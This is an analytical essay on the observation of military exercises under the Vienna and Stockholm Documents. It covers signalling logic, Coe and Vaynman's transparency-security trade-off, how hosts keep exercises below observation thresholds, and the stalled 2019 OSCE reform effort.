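If observers can look around freely, only a host that is not planning an attack will invite them. A neighbouring state can therefore safely stay calm if it receives an invitation, but has good reason to prepare for an attack if it doesn't.

The signal fails if the host can manage the visit so tightly that the observers have only a 10 per cent chance of recognising the preparations. The attacker now loses 6 units by inviting them and gains 12. Because both kinds of host send invitations, receiving one leaves the neighbour's estimate of the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. Even if its officers return having seen nothing suspicious, the estimate falls only to about 9 per cent. With these numbers, an attacker will invite observers if their chance of recognising an attack is below 25 per cent, and a neighbour that relaxes on receiving the invitation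 is doing what the attacker wants.

The signal can also fail because nobody sends it. If an innocent host expected the visit to harm it by more than 5 units, perhaps because it had valuable secrets to protect, it would refuse observers, just as an attacker would. The neighbour could not then tell the two apart.

An invitation reveals less about a host when observation is compulsory. Suppose that any host loses 15 units by breaking the agreement. With an open visit, an attacker can expect a net loss of 10 units if it invites observers (a gain of 12 minus a loss of 22) and 15 if it refuses, so it invites them and hopes that they miss something. Both kinds of host now invite observers, and the neighbour has to rely on what its officers see. If they have a 50 per cent chance of recognising preparations and find none, the neighbour's estimate of the chance that the host is an attacker falls from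 10 per cent to about 5, so a compulsory visit can still be useful.

Shakirov, writing for the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, gave Moscow advice close to this argument. NATO officials were complaining that Russia deliberately kept its exercises just below 13,000 troops to avoid observation, and that it had not held one above that threshold since 1991. Shakirov answered that Russia was meeting its formal commitments, but suggested that it hold one exercise under full observation as a "symbolic gesture", ideally in return for a step by the other side. Russia opposed rewriting the Vienna Document at the time, and it could make this gesture without agreeing to do so.

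He argued that Russia would lose if the document's measures fell into disuse, because they made NATO's activities more transparent to Russia and had a "deterring effect". He added that Russia could also use the measures to calm neighbours who feared it, once relations with Europe had recovered.

Russia's neighbours would have learned something if it had admitted observers, because it had been able to avoid doing so for so long. But one open exercise reveals little about the next. A government could show observers an exercise in the north while preparing an attack under cover of another in the south, so the neighbours would need to see Russia admit observers regularly before they were much reassured.

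### States without satellites

Observation adds most to the knowledge of the states that have the fewest other sources of information. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's exercises from space, but Austria, Finland and Switzerland could not, and as neutral states they had no allies obliged to share such pictures. An observation agreement gives every participating state the same right to send two observers, so Austrian observers see as much of an exercise as American observers do.

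Some of these states were very close to large exercises. In August 1984 West Germany notified other states of a September manoeuvre with 55,000 troops in an area that reached Passau, on the Austrian border. *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1985), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the manoeuvre.

At Stockholm, the neutral and non-aligned states' joint proposal of 9 March 1984 called for more exchange of information and for notice of both major exercises and smaller ones held close together in time and place. It also called for ceilings on the number of troops in a manoeuvre and restrictions on where states could deploy the forces needed for a sustained offensive. These states did not base their case on satellites. They could appeal to the principle of equal treatment because the conference's mandate, as quoted in an annex to the Stockholm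 Document, rested on "equality of rights, balance and reciprocity".

Openness was a greater burden for some states than for others, even though all had equal rights. In his SIPRI yearbook chapter on the Stockholm conference, Karl Birnbaum thought that the neutral states might refuse to give sensitive information about their purely defensive forces unless the major powers accepted limits on their activities. NATO disliked such limits because it had to concentrate its forces in a small and crowded part of West Germany. But the conference took decisions by consensus, so NATO needed the neutral states' agreement to get the openness it wanted.

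The equal-access argument assumes that a small state has no better source of information and can spare trained officers to use its two places. This is less often true than it was in 1984. Companies now sell detailed satellite images to governments that cannot launch their own satellites, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, whose members share intelligence. The argument is probably strongest today for a country such as Moldova, which has a small army and no powerful ally to pass on intelligence.

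### Talking to commanders and troops

Visiting officers can ask soldiers about their orders. Experienced observers can also judge whether a headquarters is improvising or following a plan, and whether the troops seem to understand the exercise they are supposed to be in. This gives their governments evidence about the exercise's purpose that satellite images do not contain, and helps them judge the exercise better.

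Supporters also claim that these meetings build trust. According to Richter, the first mutual observations under the Stockholm Document, in Central Europe in 1987, confirmed that states were complying, and professional contacts between officers helped build mutual trust. Von Arx lists easier military contacts among the Vienna Document's achievements, alongside transparency and early warning. By 2019 such contacts had become scarcer because the West had frozen co-operation in the NATO-Russia Council. Shakirov valued the Vienna Document partly as a working channel between NATO and Russian armed forces.

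Such contacts are also worth keeping up when little is happening, because governments have no time to set up an inspection system in a crisis. Schelling, who had a nuclear test ban in mind, therefore recommended building one in advance with more capacity than its routine work required. Inspectors whom both sides already trusted, with transport and communications at hand, could then help each side show that it was not attacking. Officers who spend a week at an exercise every few years would provide much less capacity, but they would at least know the procedures and some of the people.

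The claim about evidence assumes that the people observers meet know the exercise's purpose. A government planning an attack can hide the plan from battalion commanders until the last moment, so they would reassure observers in good faith. Even skilful questioning would not reveal a plan the commanders had never heard of, though they might mention orders that make little sense for an exercise, such as to draw far more ammunition than the scenario needs.

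It is also hard to know how much trust the contacts created. The 1987 observations took place while East-West relations were improving quickly for other reasons. Richter himself concludes that states could strengthen and apply the early measures only once they had reached a general understanding about détente, the relaxation of tension between the blocs. Von Arx reports wide agreement after the 2008 war in Georgia that the Vienna Document "cannot substitute for the lack of political will".

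## The case that observers learn too much

An officer who can judge whether an exercise is harmless can also judge how well the army would fight. Both judgements come from watching troops at work and questioning the people in charge, and no rule can make an observer forget what he learned about the army's ability to fight. Governments call observation intrusive because it lets outsiders into places that an army normally keeps closed, and sensitive because some of what they learn there could help an enemy.

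### What a trained officer can learn

Suppose foreign observers watch a brigade cross a river. They already know from the notification how many tanks to expect, and a satellite could confirm the number. An experienced engineer on the river bank can also time how long the bridge takes to build and notice that three of the ten bridging vehicles have broken down. He may see the brigade commander wait 40 minutes for permission to use a different crossing point. A government that expected to fight this army would value that last detail more than the tank count.

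| What the officer notices | What it suggests about the army | Would a satellite show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness: how well crews know their vehicles, how many break down | How soon it could fight, and for how long | Partly; images show a stranded vehicle but not why it stopped |
| Command delays: the time between a report and an order | How fast it can react to a surprise | No |
| Radio discipline: whether units keep messages short and in code | How easily an enemy could locate them or listen in | Not in images, though satellites that intercept radio signals might pick it up |
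| Tactics: how units spread out, move and cover one another | What it would do in battle | Partly, if a satellite passes at the right moment |
| New equipment in use: who operates it, and what they do when it fails | What the equipment is for and what it can't do | Images show the equipment but rarely how troops use it |
| Weaknesses: exhausted troops, missing spares, officers afraid to decide | Where an attacker should press | Mostly no |

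A host loses little by letting visitors count vehicles that other governments have already counted from space, but it loses more when they learn things a satellite would miss. A conversation with a battalion commander that reassures visitors about an exercise's purpose can also show them whether he understands his orders.

The harm from a single visit is hard to estimate. Observers stay for a few days, see units the host has picked, and meet soldiers who know that foreigners are watching. What they learn also goes out of date as the army retrains. But an army can't quickly change its officers' habits, so a note that they make decisions slowly may stay useful for years.

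### Why governments object

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other plans of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. This was the original "Open Skies" offer, made long before the treaty of that name. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet prime minister, answered politely, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader and the more powerful of the two, told Eisenhower in conversation that it was a plan for spying.

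Khrushchev had reason to be suspicious. Eisenhower had approved the U-2 spy plane eight months earlier, and in July 1956 the plane began photographing the Soviet Union without permission.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the CIA penetrated the United Nations teams searching Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and reportedly used inspection visits to co-ordinate with coup plotters. Observers at an exercise have far less opportunity for covert work because they follow the host's programme. But they can gather intelligence without breaking any rules, since their governments send them to watch an army and write down what they see.

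A government can object on grounds of sovereignty even if it has nothing to hide. States normally decide which foreigners may visit their armed forces, and the Vienna Document takes that choice away for exercises above the observation threshold. The objection is weak against the existing rules, since every participating state accepted them. It is stronger against proposed new rules, because any state can block them.

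A more serious difficulty is that inspections expose closed countries more than open ones. In a country with a free press and civilian-owned factories, foreign inspectors learn little that they couldn't have read. In a closed country, Coe and Vaynman point out, the same inspection may also reveal the quality of other weapons, the state of the economy, corruption, or dissent within the army. The open state can reply that its rival has long learned such things about it from the press, so inspections make the exposure more equal. American officials took this view during the Cold War, which is partly why Washington asked for inspections and Moscow resisted them.

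The Soviet Union also complained of inequality in September 1955, when Bulganin objected in a letter to Eisenhower that the Open Skies plan left out American forces and bases in other countries. Today Russia could object to the number of observers, since NATO's 32 members could send 64 to a large Russian exercise and compare notes afterwards, while Russia and Belarus together could send four to a NATO exercise.

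Visitors may also help an enemy choose targets. Iraq's presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had reason to search them, but Saddam Hussein lived in them. A search would have shown how his guards protected him, at a time when the United States was helping his domestic opponents. Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to explain the nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

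This objection is stronger for bases than for exercises, because a field command post will have moved by the following week but an airbase's fuel store will not. Shakirov wanted states to agree on rules for using phones and satellite-navigation devices during inspections and evaluation visits. These devices can record a building's position to within a few metres.

Some governments mainly fear embarrassment, though they are unlikely to admit it. In the mid-1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, according to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings.

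British ministers had a similar worry in the early 1930s, but with more at stake. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and a French inspector who saw the depleted stocks might have stopped believing the promise. Because the Vienna Document opens an exercise to every participating state, a host has to consider what both its allies and its rivals will think.

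### Democracies have secrets too

American forces in Europe share many of these worries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reissued their guidance on the Vienna Document in June 2022, and U.S. Air Forces in Europe–Air Forces Africa's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, the Vienna Document 2011* (2025) turns it into orders for air force units. Throughout, the orders pair openness with "operations security", the practice of keeping everyday details from revealing plans and weaknesses.

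Hosts should give evaluation visitors access "in the most open and unrestricted way possible", with due regard for security and safety. Commanders may let visitors fire small arms or try a simulator, and the instruction encourages commanders to demonstrate some of their unit's combat skills. But before foreigners arrive, security managers check the places the visitors will see, and counter-intelligence officers brief the staff who will meet them. Observers at an exercise have no right to enter operations centres or the cockpits of combat aircraft. After an evaluation visit, the unit reports the visitors' questions and its answers, so the host learns what the visitors wanted to know.

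The United States is stricter still about inspections of its airbases. The American military command in Europe limits inspectors to a briefing. It also counts flying over a base as access, and asks the host country to limit or prevent such flights. This policy makes it hard to treat a refusal of access as a sign of aggressive plans.

Western governments also did much to keep naval exercises out of the European agreements. NATO depended on ships to bring reinforcements across the Atlantic, and the United States wanted its fleets to move freely around the world. Under the Stockholm Document, as published by the U.S. Department of State, hosts are asked to mention naval gunfire in support of troops ashore, but they don't have to give notice of a fleet exercising by itself. The Soviet Union wanted notice of independent naval exercises, but in January 1986 Gorbachev proposed leaving the matter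 to a later stage of the talks.

Secrecy can explain only part of this reluctance. Anyone may sail near a fleet on the high seas, and Soviet intelligence ships regularly followed NATO exercises. Announcing an exercise would have revealed little, except perhaps about submarines. The United States probably worried more that a duty to announce naval movements would lead to limits on them, and such limits would have hurt a naval power more than a land power.

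Russia raised the subject again before the OSCE's 1999 Istanbul summit, proposing naval measures for the Vienna Document. Twenty years later, Shakirov advised Russia to try again by proposing exchanges of information about navies and visits to naval bases. He also wanted states to report forces that rotate through other countries, and to agree on inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe.

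These were Shakirov's suggestions for future talks, but Russia officially opposed changing the Vienna Document in isolation. It demanded that NATO end its containment policy, and it wanted to restore normal relations and update conventional arms control as a whole. Shakirov explains that Russia thought reissuing the document while European security was getting worse would falsely suggest that co-operation was continuing.

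Each side mostly wanted the other to disclose more. NATO wanted to see more of Russia's snap exercises and those just below the observation threshold. Shakirov's list focused on ships, rotating troops and missile defences, where the United States and its allies had more to disclose. A bargain could cover both lists, but Russia's political conditions stood in the way of negotiating one.

### When openness changes the military balance

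Coe and Vaynman base a general theory on the fear of revealing too much. They ask why states so rarely agree to limit their arms when doing so could save both sides money. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could let its rival inspect everything. States hold back because thorough inspection may also show the rival how to defeat them.

In their model, state A worries that state B will build up its arms. In each period, B can spend $k$ on arming, and the attempt succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If B is open to monitors and tries to arm, A receives a warning with probability $\tau_o$. If B is closed, A has only its own intelligence and receives a warning with the lower probability $\tau_c$. A can respond by going to war or arming itself, and both count as costly conflict in the model.

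$W$ is what a state can expect from that conflict. The superscript indicates the state, and the subscript shows whether B is open ($o$), closed ($c$) or newly armed ($n$). $V_c$ is what a state gets if there is no deal and B stays closed, and $V_p$ is what it gets if A punishes B for cheating. Each period is worth 1 in total, and both states multiply the value of the next period by $\delta$, so the whole future is worth $1/(1-\delta)$. $S$ is the amount the two states save by keeping to the deal, which equals $1/(1-\delta)-V_p^A-V_p^B$.

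A deal with monitoring is possible only if two conditions hold:

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k+\delta\lambda[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \le \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

The first condition, for transparency, is that B must stand to lose at least as much from being discovered (the left side) as it could gain by arming in secret. The second, for security, is about the sum of what A could get by exploiting B's openness and what B could get by shutting the monitors out and arming. If that sum exceeds everything there is to share, no division can keep both of them in the deal.

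Some invented numbers show how the conditions can be incompatible. Let $\delta$ be 0.9, so that the future is worth 10, and let $k$ be 0.1 and $\lambda$ be 0.2. Without a deal, the two states enter a conflict in which A gets 5, B gets 3 and the remaining 2 is wasted. A newly armed B would get 9 from conflict. A's own intelligence would warn it only 20 per cent of the time, too rarely to deter B, so a deal needs monitors.

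Suppose that what the monitors reveal shifts value in a conflict from B to A, while the waste stays at 2. The trade-off between transparency and security is then mild if the monitors reveal little else about B's forces, and severe if they reveal a great deal.

| | Mild trade-off, 60% chance of warning | Severe trade-off, 40% chance of warning | Severe trade-off, 60% chance of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
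| A's value from conflict while B is open ($W_o^A$) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| B's value from conflict while open ($W_o^B$) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Transparency: B's expected loss against its gain from cheating | 1.22 against 1.05: met | 0.94 against 1.09: not met | 1.22 against 1.20: met |
| Security: sum of the alternatives, which may not exceed 10 | 9.54: met | 9.72: met | 10.26: not met |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No | No |

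In the last column, for instance, the security sum is 1 + 0.9 × 6.2 − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3) = 10.26. The monitors would catch B often enough to deter it from cheating, but A would learn so much from them that at least one state would do better by breaking the deal. Choosing a level of monitoring between 40 and 60 per cent doesn't help. If A's advantage grows steadily with openness, the deal is transparent enough only above about 57 per cent and secure enough only below about 50.

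The model deals with limits on arms, so it applies to military exercises only by analogy. Observers at an exercise mainly check the host's description of it, looking for a disguised attack or an understated exercise. But the model still explains why an innocent host might refuse observers. The host may worry that they will find its exercise harmless but also see that its army is weak, and that this weakness could tempt their government to attack.

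Hosts may also fear revealing strengths. Coe and Vaynman cite research by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev on why a state may hide a capability even when showing it could prevent a war. If the state revealed the capability, its opponent would find a way to counter it.

A strong army may also gain from being observed, because its claim to have well-trained troops is more convincing when foreign officers have watched them. Armies often use exercises to impress. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this benefit because they assume that monitoring never reveals information that helps the monitored state, which would publish such information anyway.

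In a later article, *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish two features that make a technology hard to control. Inspectors need to see more when its military and civilian uses look alike, and they will learn more than they need to when it is closely tied to other military or economic activities. Tanks are easy to tell apart from civilian vehicles, so the first feature causes little trouble. The second is a problem at exercises, because tanks operate alongside radios, headquarters and supply units that the host would rather not reveal.

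### The evidence and the critics

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always when they tried to visit sites connected with the regime's own security. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to that security. The regime could not prove that it had suspended the programmes without accepting this danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

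Other scholars, including Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, have argued that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman answer that enough inspectors with permanent access to every possible site could have proved it, and that the American-led Iraq Survey Group did so after the invasion. The group's success shows that the search was technically possible, but by then there was no regime left to protect, so it is little evidence of what Saddam could have accepted.

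The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. The great powers limited large warships, which take years to build and which spies and journalists could count in the shipyards. They agreed on no limits for armies or air forces. To check such limits, governments would have needed inspectors to tell airliners from potential bombers, and Britain did not want inspectors in its depots.

In the Cold War, the two superpowers first limited missiles that satellites could count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles travelled on mobile launchers. The United States initially demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. The two sides settled on narrower inspections that both considered safe enough.

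Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Their cases therefore matter, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused. In their account of the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders dropped their resistance to inspection partly because they stopped believing their generals' warnings about security. If officials can exaggerate the danger of inspection for their own reasons, a government's complaints about spying are poor evidence of how severe the trade-off is.

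Some critics think deals fail mainly for other reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states negotiate to gain an advantage over their rivals as well as to disarm or make war less likely. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so this motive alone can't explain why deals fail. They answer those who blame domestic politics by arguing that hawks at home demand more inspection than the other side can safely allow.

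Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreement is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, while the United States wants to preserve it. An article in War on the Rocks examines a broader range of past agreements and finds that states can reach them in tense periods as well as calm ones, though they have to balance transparency against secrecy. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* takes a position between the two. It accepts that espionage is a real problem, but says both sides must first be open in principle to a deal, and today they don't appear to be.

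The last view fits the dispute over the Vienna Document best. Russia had formally accepted compulsory observers since 1986, and its stated reasons for refusing to update the document concerned NATO's policy. Fear of exposure may have made refusal more attractive, but it doesn't explain why Russia was willing to negotiate on the document a few years earlier.

### Exercises without observers in Asia

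Outside Europe, some rivals have agreed to announce exercises without letting each other watch them. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in April 1991, four years after a huge Indian exercise called Brasstacks led Pakistan to move its own forces and the two countries came close to war. They promised to give notice of major exercises, to keep them away from the border, and not to point the main force at the other side. The agreement covers large naval exercises, which the European rules leave out, but it does not provide for observers.

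The agreement that India and China signed in November 1996 gives neither side a right to observe the other's exercises, though either may ask for clarification. Both undertook to avoid exercises of more than one division, or about 15,000 troops, close to the Line of Actual Control, which separates their forces in the Himalayas. They must also announce exercises there with more than about 5,000 troops, a lower threshold than the Vienna Document's 9,000.

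In April of the same year, China had signed an agreement in Shanghai with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The five states agreed to tell one another about important military activities within 100 kilometres of their borders, and to invite one another to observe exercises. Much of the Russian border with China lies well east of the Urals, where the Vienna Document doesn't apply. China was therefore willing to accept foreign observers on one frontier, but the agreement it signed seven months later for another frontier didn't provide for them.

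None of the three texts explains the difference, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The two agreements without observers look like what Coe and Vaynman call "closed" deals, which work because each side can check on the other by itself. A division assembling near a border is hard to hide from patrols, aircraft and radio interception. India also disputes territory with both neighbours, and a government might hesitate to accept an invitation to watch an exercise on land that it claims, in case accepting looked like recognising the other side's claim.

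The Shanghai agreement is harder to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's expectation that open societies will reach agreements more easily than closed ones. India had a free press and competitive elections, while China was a one-party state, yet China and four former Soviet republics agreed to invite observers and India did not. Coe and Vaynman could reply that their prediction is about adversaries, and that the Shanghai states were hardly adversaries by 1996. China and its former Soviet neighbours had been settling their border disputes since the early 1990s, and the four former Soviet republics already belonged to the OSCE, whose members had been inviting one another's officers to exercises for years.

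## The case that observers are shown too little

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that observers learn too little for their visits to reassure anyone. They say a host can arrange a large exercise so that on paper it is too small for the rules to apply, and can choose and stage what visitors see. They add that exercises are now better monitored by satellites and open-source analysis, the study of public material such as press reports and commercial images. New thresholds might stop hosts from avoiding observers, but hosts would still control what observers see.

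### Keeping a large exercise below the thresholds

The force in the earlier worked example has 14,000 troops and 280 tanks. If the host plans a single exercise for it, the host must give 42 days' notice and invite observers. But the host could divide the force between two headquarters, one commanding 8,500 troops and 160 tanks and the other 5,500 troops and 120 tanks. Each exercise would then be below the thresholds of 9,000 troops and 250 tanks. As long as armoured vehicles and artillery also stay below their thresholds, the host need not notify or invite anyone, even if the two exercises take place in the same week in neighbouring areas.

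This works for a force of any size. To keep $N$ troops below a threshold of $T$, the host needs $N/(T-1)$ separate exercises, rounded up. A host with 100,000 troops could avoid observers by dividing them into eight exercises, and avoid notification as well by dividing them into twelve. Either division would also avoid the limits on how often a state may hold very large exercises. The troops lose the chance to practise fighting together if the host really separates them, but not if it separates them only on paper.

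Splitting is possible because the thresholds apply to troops under a "single operational command". The Joint Chiefs of Staff define this as the headquarters that controls the activity and has the authority to assign operational missions to the forces in the field. Brigades from different divisions count together if one headquarters gives them their missions, regardless of the army's peacetime organisation.

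The definition leaves room for argument over who commands an exercise. Suppose the general staff plans both halves of the split exercise, gives them the same fictional enemy and receives reports from both commanders. A suspicious neighbour would say that this is one exercise, because the general staff can assign missions to all 14,000 troops. The host would reply that each headquarters is running its own exercise and the general staff is running neither. Some condition about command is necessary, since a large army always has unrelated units training somewhere, but it lets the host decide where one exercise ends and the next begins.

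The host could also keep the force together and hold a 70-hour snap exercise, which is just too short to give observers a right to attend.

Schaller lists two more methods. A host can include troops that the rules don't cover, such as paramilitary units or a navy's land forces. If 1,500 of the 14,000 troops were paramilitaries, only 12,500 would count. A host can also place the exercise on the edge of the zone of application.

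| How the host runs the exercise | Largest force that counts as one exercise | Notice to other states | Duty to invite observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned exercise | 14,000 troops, 280 tanks | 42 days ahead | Yes |
| Two planned exercises under separate commands | 8,500 troops, 160 tanks | None | No |
| One snap exercise of 70 hours | 14,000 troops, 280 tanks | When the troops move | No |
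| One planned exercise with 1,500 paramilitaries | 12,500 troops, 280 tanks | 42 days ahead | No |

Western officials have mostly accused Russia of using these methods. Ben Hodges, then the US Army's commander in Europe, said of the Zapad exercise in 2017 that Russia and Belarus "broke it up into all these little exercises", according to Fox News' *US Army chief says Russia war games broke observer rules*. But according to the arms-control researcher Schmidt in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management*, many countries commonly put major units under different commands to stay below the thresholds.

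Critics disagree about whether this breaks the rules. Shakirov's *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days* (2019) says that Western officials generally speak of loopholes, not violations, because Russia keeps to the letter of the document. In *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, Igor Sutyagin accuses Russia of violating the document by announcing false troop numbers and by presenting one plan as several exercises. The difference matters for reform because a tighter definition of an exercise could stop a host from splitting its forces but not from announcing false numbers, which other states would need some way to check.

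### Inspections without an invitation

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that a state can request an inspection whether or not the host has announced anything. Suppose a neighbour asks to inspect the 70-hour snap exercise as soon as it receives the notification. The host must admit the inspectors within 36 hours, so they can watch at least the last 34 hours of the exercise and the first 14 hours of the troops' departure. But if the neighbour waits a day and a half before asking, its inspectors may arrive after the exercise has ended.

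The split exercise is harder to catch because the neighbour receives no notification of where to look. The neighbour would need satellite images or a tip to find the troops. Its inspectors could then ask officers in both places who gives them their missions and whether they are fighting the same imaginary enemy.

Inspections did reassure some governments in 2014. According to Schmidt, they indicated that major Russian manoeuvres outside the Ukrainian conflict area were not directed against other countries. But he considers three inspections a year too few for a long conflict, and teams of four too small for a crisis. Inspections also don't help if a state refuses them all. Russia stopped implementing the Vienna Document altogether after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and no longer accepts inspections or evaluation visits, according to Graef's *Not so quiet on the Western Front*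 (European Leadership Network, 2025).

### Evasion as a warning

Neighbours can still learn from a refusal. Schmidt argues that how far a state disregards its arms-control commitments can itself be an early warning of conflict. On this view, the rules are useful even when a state breaks them, because without them its neighbours would have no violation to notice.

How much a neighbour learns when a host avoids observers depends on how often innocent hosts also avoid them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neighbour begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that the host is planning an attack, and that nine in ten attackers would avoid observers. If only one in ten innocent hosts did so, avoidance would raise the neighbour's suspicion to 50 per cent. If eight in ten did so, it would rise only to about 11 per cent. The common practice of splitting exercises therefore does harm even when nobody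 is planning a war, because it makes lawful evasion almost worthless as a warning. An open breach is more informative because fewer innocent states have a reason to commit one.

Governments also have to act on the warning. Graef says non-compliance must have clear consequences, but governments have often failed to treat it as a signal of political intent. He blames misplaced trust, and poor communication between intelligence services and arms-control officials. In Georgia in 2008, an observation flight in April and an inspection in June both pointed to unusual military preparations, but according to Schmidt nobody took these signs seriously before the war began in August.

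### What a host can stage

A host that admits observers can still limit them to a staged display. Graef warns that observation builds confidence only if visitors see "full-scale combat activities rather than small, staged segments". He also thinks short briefings for military attachés, the officers posted to embassies, are not enough.

A host could, for example, take observers to a river crossing that its engineers had rehearsed all week. The bridge, the tanks and the commander's explanation would all be real, but the observers would learn only what one battalion did that morning and very little about the other 13,000 troops.

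Compulsory observation limits how much a host can hide, because the host must show observers units from every division and give them a map of the forces. If the map shows a brigade 30 kilometres to the north that never appears in the programme, the observers can ask why. The host may still keep them away from the brigade, but they will say so in their reports.

Voluntary visits carry none of these duties, so the staging objection is much stronger against them. At the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019), Russia said it would keep inviting attachés accredited in Moscow to exercises below the thresholds and had often given voluntary notice of its snap exercises. The American delegation told the same meeting that states would almost certainly not apply voluntary measures equally, and that such measures could not replace binding ones. A host could keep an exercise at 12,500 troops,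 show attachés only a favorable afternoon, and take credit for openness. RUSI notes that the official numbers for Zapad-2025 were below the observation threshold, so the American visit to Belarus in 2025 was also voluntary.

Observers can't treat a polished show as a sign of bad intentions, because an army that is only training also wants to look good. They can only give less weight to what they have seen. In the signalling example above, staging is one way an attacker could make an invitation worth the risk. But Graef gives no example of a host spoiling an observation this way, so it is hard to say how often it happens.

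Drones might help. Shakirov suggests states discuss using them instead of crewed survey flights during observations. Graef also thinks they could improve monitoring, provided states first test them and agree on rules to protect military secrets. A drone would reduce staging only if observers could choose where to send it. A host would probably resist that because the visit would start to resemble an inspection.

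### Satellites and open sources

If the host controls the visit, a government may prefer sources that the host doesn't control. According to the BBC's *Zapad*, even without full observer teams, NATO countries followed the 2017 Zapad exercise with satellites and with aircraft whose radar could reach into western Russia. Analysts can also compare an exercise with earlier ones. One analyst quoted in *Russia's Zapad 2025*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, thought the exercise could serve as cover for something else and planned to judge it against the "historical intelligence" on its predecessors.

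Some of the best open sources are the host's own officers. Sutyagin added up the units that Russian and Belarusian commanders had publicly linked to the 2017 exercise and arrived at 65,000 to 70,000 troops, against an official figure of 12,700. Hodges guessed "over 40,000". Both estimates are well above the official figure, but they are also far apart. Sutyagin's method assumes that units took part at close to full strength, which an observer in the field could have checked.

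Satellites are better than observers at following the parts of an exercise that the host doesn't have to show. In the September example, images could show whether the troops went home after the compulsory observation ended.

Images reveal much less about purpose. A photograph of 280 tanks beside a railway looks the same whether the crews are waiting for a train home or for an order to advance. Later photographs will eventually show which it was, but perhaps too late. Graef therefore argues that governments need more than national intelligence to distinguish political messages and deterrence from real preparations for war.

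This makes satellites useful alongside observers but not a good replacement for them. Images can reveal a second exercise that the host never announced, and inspectors can then visit it. But images can't show, as an invitation does, that a host is willing to let foreign officers in, because satellites photograph willing and unwilling hosts alike.

### Attempts to close the gaps

In October 2019, Germany presented the OSCE with a package in which 32 participating states had combined their earlier proposals. It would have lowered the thresholds for notification and observation, made large snap exercises more transparent, and provided a way to gather impartial information quickly about unusual military activities. It also included what the American delegation called "modest" increases in the number of inspections and the size of teams. Germany had drawn up the package with its NATO partners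 and with Finland and Sweden, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany presents proposals to the OSCE on adjusting the Vienna Document* (2019).

Lower thresholds make sense because smaller forces now have more powerful weapons, as an OSCE press release points out. But they would make splitting exercises harder without ending it. If the states halved the observation threshold to 6,500 troops, the host in the example could still avoid observers by holding three exercises instead of two. A host could also hold any number of single-brigade exercises, because one brigade alone never triggers the ordinary thresholds. To stop this, states would also have to change the rule on command, as Schaller proposes. They could count exercises held close together in time and place as one, similar to what the neutral states proposed in 1984.

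Larger inspection teams would also help. Schaller notes that a bigger team could divide in two and visit both halves of a split exercise on the same day. It would also have room for inspectors from other countries. Slovakia told the 2019 meeting that it took part in verification only through international teams. It also warned that states had been cutting the money and staff they set aside for the Vienna Document, so some might struggle to use a larger quota of inspections.

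The package needed the agreement of all 57 states, and Russia refused. Its delegation repeated that NATO would first have to end its "containment" policy, and objected to NATO troops in the Baltic states, Poland and Romania. It also recalled that Russia had made 25 proposals between 2003 and 2014, and said that the United States and several other countries had blocked a draft decision on modernisation in 2009. At the United Nations, a Russian diplomat said that even a technical reissue made "no sense" amid the confrontation, according to TASS's *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document*.

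Spain had asked the other states to judge the package on its technical merits. Those merits seem to have made little difference, since Russia rejected the package even though it included larger inspection teams, which the American delegation said was originally a Russian idea. Russia also had little reason to give up the existing rules. As Sutyagin points out, it had full access to information about other countries' exercises while keeping its own out of observers' sight.

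Supporters of an update kept pressing for one in a later joint statement, which the UK government published as *OSCE Ministerial Council*. It called for substantial progress by the OSCE ministers' meeting in 2021. The document had still not been updated when the ministers met that December, and Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months later.

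## What fifty years of observed exercises show

Compulsory observation worked well from 1987 to 1990, then became rare because few exercises were large enough to require it. Russia has kept almost all of its large exercises outside the observation rules since the Soviet Union broke up, and it stopped accepting inspections shortly before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. There is some evidence that observers reassure a host's neighbours, more evidence that a host can keep observers away, and little public evidence on whether observers take home valuable secrets.

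### Voluntary invitations, 1975–1986

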